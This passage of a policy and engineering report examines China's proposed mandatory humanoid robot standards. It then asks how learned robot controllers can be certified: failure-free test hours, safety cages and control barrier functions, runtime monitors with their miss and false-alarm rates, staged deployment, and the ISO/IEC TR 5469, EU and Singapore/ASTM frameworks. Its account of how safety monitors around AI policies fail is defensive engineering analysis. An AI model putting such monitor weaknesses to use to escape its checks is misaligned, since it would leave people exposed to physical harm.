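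Dependence is just as hard to establish. Researchers would have to follow users for months, and even then a user may rely on the robot because they were already lonely when they bought it. The committee could instead regulate the design. The science ministry's guidelines, for example, tell developers of companion robots not to optimise for longer use. An auditor can check part of this by looking at the score that developers trained the robot to maximise. A laboratory could also end 100 conversations with "good night, I'm going to bed" and count how often the robot tries to keep the user talking.

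Such rules would miss some harm, but makers would know what they have to do. That clarity matters much more in a mandatory standard than in a pledge. The Shanghai guidelines of 2024 told companies to respect human dignity without defining it, and no company had to stop selling robots as a result. One reason MIIT now gives for the new standard is that distorted emotional bonds between people and robots threaten human dignity. If the final text is equally vague, two inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same robot.

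MIIT also has to show that the ethics standard should be mandatory. A rule against electric shocks clearly protects health and safety, which is one of the permitted grounds for a mandatory standard. MIIT could defend the limit on companionship by arguing that dependence harms mental health, especially in children, but it would need evidence.

Stan reports that the proposal would set duties for developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers. This goes beyond what a technical standard normally does. If Chen and Liu are right that such a standard gets its force from other laws, a clause requiring a regulator to investigate complaints would have little effect unless a law already imposed that duty.

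### Deleting data and keeping evidence

Two of the nine projects could conflict. The ethics standard would require robots to delete stored data within set time limits, while the data-recording standard would presumably require them to keep some. Suppose a home robot has to delete its camera images after 24 hours. A woman slips on liquid the robot spilled, thinks she has only a bruise, and learns three days later that she has broken her hip. By then, the robot has deleted the images that might have explained the spill.

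If separate groups draft the two standards without coordinating, a maker may be unable to comply with both. The committees can prevent this by agreeing on the exceptions. For example, the owner could have a button that locks the recordings after any accident, even one in which the robot hit nothing. The rule on destroying a scrapped robot's data needs a similar exception.

### Sale, import and inspection

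The ban on products that fail a mandatory standard also covers imports, so a foreign company couldn't import a companion robot that lacks an emotional-mode switch. For exports, the Standardization Law lets the buyer and seller set technical requirements by contract. A Chinese maker could sell a version without the switch abroad, though many will probably find it cheaper to build a single version for all markets.

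Market inspectors can already take products from shops and warehouses for laboratory testing, but there is no mandatory standard specifically for humanoids to test against. The proposed standards would provide one. The 2018 version of the Product Quality Law allows regulators to confiscate goods that fail national health and safety standards and to fine the company up to three times the goods' value. This threat is credible for the electrical and mechanical standards but much weaker for a ban on inducing dependence, because a laboratory can't determine in a spot check whether a robot violates it.

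Mandatory standards would also help injured people, because a robot that fails one counts as defective. If a robot crushed someone's finger, that person could cite a failed mechanical test and would then have to prove only that the failure caused the injury.

Inspectors would have more trouble with software updates. A robot from a warehouse runs the software it left the factory with, while the same model in someone's home may have received ten updates since. An update could make the robot's speech more affectionate or its arm faster. To catch such changes, inspectors would have to test robots in use or load the current software before testing, and the standard would have to make clear that it also applies after an update.

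Robots sold before the standards take effect would most likely be exempt. Makers could use software updates to add a notice or an emotional-mode switch to many of them, but not to add padding or safer joints.

### Red lines and market access

The notice follows from plans that TC8, the ministry's committee for humanoid robots, described in August. Yin Chengxin of its secretariat told Yang Pengyue that the committee would speed up mandatory standards on product safety, algorithm ethics, and data privacy. The December list closely matches those plans. Four projects cover hardware safety, and several others deal with data. Algorithm ethics is only one field within the ethics proposal.

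Yin also promised "red-line" standards (红线标准) built around the main risks of humanoids and the technical means of protecting against them. A red line is a limit that no maker may cross. Clear examples would be a maximum force on a person's chest and a ban on touching someone intimately without confirmation. Yin described the committee's wider safety framework as one in which people can identify risks, constrain a robot's behaviour and trace responsibility. The nine projects do a good deal to help trace responsibility, through the identity code and data recording, but much less to constrain behaviour outside intimate and emotional contact.

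The other part of the plan, a market-access system based on built-in safety, is still missing. A mandatory standard doesn't by itself require anyone to approve a robot before it goes on sale. A maker can test its own product, and an inspector may find a fault only after customers have bought thousands. Under China's compulsory certification scheme, by contrast, listed products need a certificate before a company may sell or import them. MIIT could ask for humanoids to be added to that list, or TC8 could propose a separate scheme. By early December, the committee did not seem to have announced which it prefers or who would do the testing.

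Approval before sale would protect the first buyers, who would otherwise find the faults themselves. But a three-month approval would take up between an eighth and a quarter of the one to two years that EngineAI's founder estimates a humanoid stays competitive. Repeating the full procedure after every update would be unworkable, but without any retesting, the certificate would cover a model that the robot no longer runs. A sensible scheme would repeat only the tests whose results an update could change. For example, a new tone of voice might require another check for emotional dependence, while a new vision-language-action (VLA) model would also require the tests on contact.

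### The makers' role and early reactions

UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard, according to Stan. Their engineers know which behaviours a maker can switch off and what a robot can store. UBTECH also has a direct commercial interest in the result, because a strict limit on companionship could make its U1 companion robots less attractive than a vague one would.

Industry experts and regulators were already calling for clear ethical boundaries for companion robots in July, a week after UBTECH presented the U1, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). Three days after MIIT published its list, no maker or scholar seemed to have responded to it in public. Companies may not object to the general aims, which place no burden on them until the text sets numerical limits. Disputes are more likely once a draft specifies how long a robot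 may keep a recording or how hard it may push a person. The drafters could prepare for these disputes by involving carers, psychologists and families who already live with these robots.

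## Whether a learned controller can be certified as safe

A mandatory standard could forbid dangerous movements, but a laboratory would still need a way to show that a robot complies. Engineers can look up the failure rate of a relay or a brake, but not of a learned policy. Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that the techniques in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, don't work for "black box" software, whose inner workings nobody can analyse. The remaining option is to run the robot and count its failures, which takes an enormous amount of time when failures are very rare.

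### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that a robot runs for T hours without one is e^(−λT). A maker wants to show that λ is below one in a million, the upper limit for performance level d. At 95% confidence, a robot that just misses this target may have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test, so

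e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

For a target of λ = 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the required test time T is about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one robot would need 342 years and a thousand robots about four months. If one dangerous failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. Even a robot ten times safer than the target has a 26% chance of at least one dangerous failure in the first three million hours.

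The same arithmetic applies to tasks. If a robot completes N independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate ε that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − ε)^N = 0.05. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this formula to AI agents that need a person's approval and reports that after ten trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%.

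| Claim to prove at 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| At least 90% of grasps succeed | 29 grasps |
| At least 99% of grasps succeed | 299 grasps |
| Less than one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Less than one dangerous failure in a million hours | 3 million hours |

A laboratory can check the 90% grasping threshold in the new Chinese standards within an hour, but the result is almost useless for judging safety. A robot that attempts 60 grasps an hour and fails at 10% of them fails six million times in a million hours. The safety target allows fewer than one dangerous failure in that time, so fewer than one in six million of the failed grasps could be dangerous.

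Car makers have the same problem. According to *Certified Control* (2021), self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) considers a stricter target, fewer than one death per billion hours, which would take several billion hours of testing to demonstrate.

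Laboratories can save time by staging dangerous situations more often than they occur in normal use. If a child runs into a robot's path once in 1,000 hours, 3,000 such encounters would occur in three million hours. A laboratory with a moving dummy could stage all 3,000 in 50 hours, at one a minute. This works only for hazards that someone has thought of, and only if the dummy moves like a child.

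Evidence from other sources can also reduce the testing needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a Bayesian method that combines test results with engineers' prior confidence. For example, engineers might be 80% sure that a robot fails once in ten million hours, and think that otherwise it fails once in 100,000. About 157,000 failure-free hours would then make them 95% sure of the lower rate. If the higher rate were instead once in 500,000 hours, they would need about 820,000 failure-free hours. The saving depends on assumptions that are hard to check for a new kind of controller.

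### How an update weakens the evidence

The calculation assumes that λ stays the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that, for cars, this requires a "finalised" version in an unchanging environment. If a maker retrains the policy after 2.9 million hours, nobody knows whether the new version has the same failure rate, and strictly speaking the count starts again at zero.

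A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, collects three million hours in about eight weeks. With monthly updates, though, each version runs for only about 1.7 million hours. Even with no failures, the maker could show only that the dangerous failure rate is below 1.8 per million hours. A company with 200 robots would need seven and a half years without an update to reach three million hours. In both cases the evidence comes from customers' robots, so the public bears the risk of the test. Someone also has to notice and report every dangerous failure, or the count will be too low.

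Engineers can keep some of the old evidence if they can show how much the old and new versions have in common. The study of cars treats the failure rates before and after a change as two related unknowns. It also suggests that a constant failure rate might still be a fair approximation, because safety systems without machine learning may prevent most accidents whatever the learned part does.

### A separate layer around the policy

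This is also the usual approach in robotics. The maker leaves the policy uncertified and certifies a simpler controller that can overrule it:

1. The policy outputs a movement, such as moving the hand forward at 1.5 m/s.
2. The safety controller, on its own processor, reads the speed and position of the joints and the distance to the nearest person or forbidden zone.
3. It calculates the highest speed and force allowed at that moment.
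4. If the movement is within the limits, the controller lets it through. Otherwise it slows the movement or brakes.
5. If a sensor fails or two duplicate channels disagree, it starts a protective stop.

The controller has to act before the robot reaches a limit, because a moving arm can't stop at once. Let d be the distance from the hand to a forbidden zone, v its speed toward the zone and a the deceleration that the brakes can guarantee. The hand can stop in time as long as

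d − v² / 2a ≥ 0.

If a robot's brakes can slow its hand at 5 m/s², the hand can move at up to 2 m/s when it is 40 cm from a zone it must not enter, 1 m/s at 10 cm and 0.5 m/s at 2.5 cm. The distance to the zone minus the hand's stopping distance is an example of a control barrier function. If the controller brakes whenever the next command would make this value negative, with a small allowance for its own reaction time, the hand stays out of the zone whatever the policy outputs. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it still holds after the policy is updated, but it does assume correct sensor readings and working brakes.

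The separate layer also makes the arithmetic manageable. Suppose the policy commands a dangerously fast movement once in 100 hours, and the layer fails to stop one such movement in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, an unprotected movement occurs at a rate of

(1 / 100) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 1,000,000 per hour.

Engineers can calculate the safety layer's reliability from its parts, and a few thousand hours of testing are enough to estimate how often the layer must intervene. But updating the policy can raise the combined failure rate even if the layer is unchanged. If the layer had to intervene once every hundred hours under the old policy and must do so once every ten hours under the new one, the combined rate rises tenfold.

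ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describe this design in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report uses the term "safety cage" and warns that simple limits can restrict the learned component so much that it loses its advantage.

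For cars, *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) similarly proposes putting a checkable monitor around a learned component that may fail without warning. When the monitor detects a failure, it switches the car to a safe state, and the maker can then argue for safety under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. A humanoid is harder to protect this way because its safe state usually requires it to keep its balance.

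### Why the layer can't recognise bleach

If a robot pours water into a glass, and then pours bleach from an identical jug into an identical glass, its joints move the same way, its hand exerts almost the same force, and its distance to the person is the same. A controller that receives only these quantities gets practically the same input both times, so it has to allow both or stop both, even with stricter limits or more reliable hardware.

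The maker can sometimes replace a judgment about what an object is with something a simple sensor can measure. A factory could put radio tags on every chemical container, and the safety controller could stop the hand from closing around a tagged one. A hotel could lock its cleaning products in a cupboard outside the robot's permitted zone. Both measures are practical where one company controls the objects, but less so in a home, where someone will eventually pour bleach into an unmarked bottle.

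The remaining protection has to come from a system that interprets the scene, usually another learned model. Several proposals use one, but their measured reliability is far below that of a good safety controller.

### Runtime monitors and false alarms

While a robot works, a runtime monitor can check whether the camera images resemble the training data, whether the planned movements stay within known bounds, or how uncertain the model seems. Each check has weaknesses. In a kitchen, almost every image is new in some way, and TR 5469 warns that a model can be confident even when it is wrong.

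*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a layer that checks each action against written rules, monitors its execution and can hand control to a person. In 1,000 randomised trials in simulation, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced how often robots continued unsafely from 100% of cases to 22.2%. It detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution, while the five comparison methods detected none.

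These are large improvements, but the monitor would still miss 38 of every 1,000 unauthorised actions. That is about 380 times the rate of the safety controller in the example above, which misses one in 10,000. The trials also involved no physical robot. An action counts as unauthorised only if it breaks a written rule, so an action involving bleach would count only if someone had written a rule against it.

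The headline results don't include a rate of false alarms, which matters because real hazards are rare. Suppose one task in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor catches 95% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly stops 1% of the safe ones. In a million tasks:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous task | 95 | 5 |
| Safe task | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A robot that does 480 tasks a day would raise about five false alarms daily and attempt a dangerous task about once every three weeks. Its owner would soon learn to dismiss the alarms or turn off the monitor.

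Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a draft from the small company Wybe Labs, expect the same problem in alarms that combine several signs of trouble. They recommend matching the response to the quality of the alarm. A collision or an exceeded force limit should stop the robot at once, while a doubtful signal should lead to a less disruptive response. The robot could slow down or ask "Is this water?", a question people in a kitchen would tolerate five times a day, unlike an emergency stop.

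### Checking the plan and training the model

In a plan check, the robot writes down its next steps before the arm moves, and a separate program or model compares them with a list of rules. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the methods with such a filter performed equally well at this stage, so the choice of filter mattered less than having one. None of the rival filters detected when a safe plan became unsafe during execution. If a child walks into the kitchen after the check, the robot can respond only if a monitor is still running.

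A person can check the plan instead, but this doesn't always make the robot safer. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because they haven't noticed the black ice that made it slow down. A nurse who overrides a care robot's refusal could make a similar mistake. TR 5469 also suggests showing people a simulation of the result of each decision, which may help when there is time to look at it.

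Safety training, which changes the policy itself, cut unsafe completions by Chen and colleagues' real robot arm to 0.4%, or about two in 500 trials. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3%, and that bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. The 0.4% rate is the best result measured on a physical robot for any of the proposals, but it is still far from one failure in a million hours.

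A mathematical guarantee would be stronger. Researchers can sometimes prove that small changes to an image won't change a network's answer, but TR 5469 notes that such proofs are hard to extend to large networks. Li and colleagues list certified robustness over a robot's whole sequence of movements as an open problem. Even such a proof would not show that the robot's actions are safe, because a robot that wrongly pours bleach could do so consistently under slightly different lighting.

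A maker could also use two checkers. If each misses 5% of hazards independently, together they miss 0.25%. But models trained on similar data tend to miss the same things. TR 5469 therefore recommends different teams, training data and sensors. A maker that claims independence should measure how often both checkers fail on the same scene.

### Staged deployment

A company can start with a few robots under close supervision and remove the supervisors as evidence of safety accumulates. Singapore does this with driverless shuttles, which carry a safety operator until they meet its standards for autonomous vehicles, according to ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026). A humanoid could begin in a locked storeroom, move to a staffed hotel corridor and only later enter guests' rooms.

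The rule for promoting a robot to unattended work needs a numerical threshold. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in at most 0.5% of tasks, a company needs 598 runs in a row without a failure. If every failure resets the count, a robot with a true failure rate of 0.1% needs about 820 runs on average to pass, and one with a rate of exactly 0.5% needs about 3,800. A robot that fails 0.5% of the time still has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 100 unattended tasks.

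*Scan the Skill* also points out that the trials measure the failure rate while a person is reviewing the work, but the operator needs to know the rate when nobody is. An employee who moves a bottle out of the way before the robot reaches for it prevents a failure that nobody records. Supervisors should therefore log each time they help, and the company should count each instance as a possible failure.

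### Safety cases and what to repeat after an update

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For the hotel humanoid, it might include these claims:

- The robot can't hit a guest too hard. The evidence is a set of collision measurements at the highest speed the safety layer allows.
- The safety layer works when needed. The evidence is a calculation from its parts and a test of every sensor.
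- The robot can't fetch cleaning products. The evidence is a lock on the cupboard and a zone limit that the robot can't change.
- The robot doesn't fall on guests. The evidence would have to cover its learned balance controller, and this is the weakest part of the argument.

A safety case doesn't make the learned policy more reliable, but it requires the maker to state what the robot's safety depends on. A reviewer can then ask what happens if one of those conditions fails, for example if a cleaner leaves a cupboard open. A long, well-written safety case can still be wrong, so someone outside the company should try to refute it.

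The list also shows what needs rechecking after an update. A new VLA doesn't affect the lock or the collision measurements if the speed limit stays the same, but a new balance controller means the last claim must be checked again. Eide and Holt would define in advance which changes a maker may make without a new certificate, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical software. They would also add every confirmed failure to the tests for the next certificate.

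Between certificates, they propose measuring how far a robot's behaviour has moved from a certified region B:

Δ(t) = distance between the state S(t) and the nearest point in B.

The certificate remains valid as long as Δ is zero or within an agreed margin. The proposal acknowledges that nobody can measure Δ directly and that a maker would have to monitor several substitutes, such as changes in task performance. It also separates changes in the robot from changes in its surroundings. If a hotel turns its lobby into a nursery, the old certificate no longer applies, even though the robot may work exactly as before. The draft is useful as a design, but it contains no experiment showing that the substitutes would reveal a dangerous change soon enough.

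### ISO/IEC guidance on AI in safety functions

TR 5469 is the most developed international text on these questions. The original, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, came out in January 2024 and is still current. It contains no requirements, though Ladkin notes that courts may treat such documents as a guide to good professional practice.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models usually belong to Class II or III, and a large VLA is most likely Class III. The report then asks what the AI does:

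| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety system | A learned controller that keeps a humanoid upright during a stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but makes no decisions | A model that detects a worn sensor |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety system | A tool that helps engineers design a safety function |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A VLA whose movements make the safety layer step in more often |
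| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A VLA fully separated from the safety layer |

The report offers no adequate method for Class III technology at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, and this is the only level at which the report allows a system to keep learning during use. A robot arm with a well-separated safety layer can therefore have its safety functions certified even if its VLA can't be. A humanoid that needs a learned balance controller to stop safely can't be certified this way, because the controller is part of the safety function.

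VLAs are hard to classify as level C or D. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a clumsy VLA does that. A maker that claims level D should at least design the safety layer to handle constant use, as the worst case.

ISO and IEC are now turning the guidance into TS 22440, a technical specification with requirements. Part 1 covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI, the British standards body, says the series also considers how security threats can affect safety. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. ISO and IEC did not seem to have published any part by early December.

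Practitioners are cautious for now. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), a mailing-list post, Michael Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expected that anyone using AI for safety today would have to explain why they took the risk. He added that engineers may one day have to explain why they didn't use AI that would have prevented an accident. An early example could be a camera model that recognises a crawling child, which a laser scanner might miss.

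### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is binding and applies from January 2027, including to robots that Chinese companies sell in Europe. The 2023 text has special rules for "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change through machine learning. If a system with such behaviour performs a safety function, the maker can't certify it without an assessment by an outside body. The control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

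A separate safety layer can keep a robot within a defined movement space. Limiting a general-purpose humanoid to a defined task is much harder, because its owner gives it new tasks in ordinary language. The maker could define the task broadly, as "household help", but the rule would then exclude very little.

The duty to involve an outside body depends on which of the robot's functions are learned. A VLA that moves an arm under a conventional safety layer would probably not trigger it, while a learned system that detects people and stops the robot could. It is also debatable whether a policy is self-evolving if it changes only when the maker sends an update. If "self-evolving" is read narrowly to exclude such policies, many robots whose behaviour changes every month would be exempt.

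Perlo and colleagues criticise the overlap between the EU's machinery rules and its AI Act as confusing. The two now also follow different timetables. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The Singapore and ASTM white paper

The government agency Enterprise Singapore and the American standards organisation ASTM International published their white paper in June 2026. It grew out of a workshop with more than 140 industry representatives. The two organisations consider that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 still mainly addresses pre-programmed robots, and that a one-time certificate is not enough for a system that keeps changing.

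ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore want each certificate to cover only a particular setting, such as a hospital ward, and want checks to continue throughout a robot's life. They recommend independent "guardian" systems outside the neural network, including control barrier functions, as well as runtime monitors and black-box recorders. They also suggest five levels of maturity, from improvised testing to formal mathematical verification. A buyer could use such a scale to compare the quality of the evidence for two robots. The Chinese grades of autonomy don't measure the quality of evidence.

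The paper is less convincing on numbers. It reports that a policy with 95% accuracy in the laboratory often drops to 60% in the field, but cites no study. It also sets no limit on failure rates or on how often a guardian may raise a false alarm.

The white paper is voluntary and is meant as preparation for standards. ASTM launched a committee on AI in manufacturing the same month to develop test methods. The partners expect their early discussions to focus on datasets and data governance, so tests for guardian systems may take longer. China already leads the ISO project on humanoid datasets, according to the paper.
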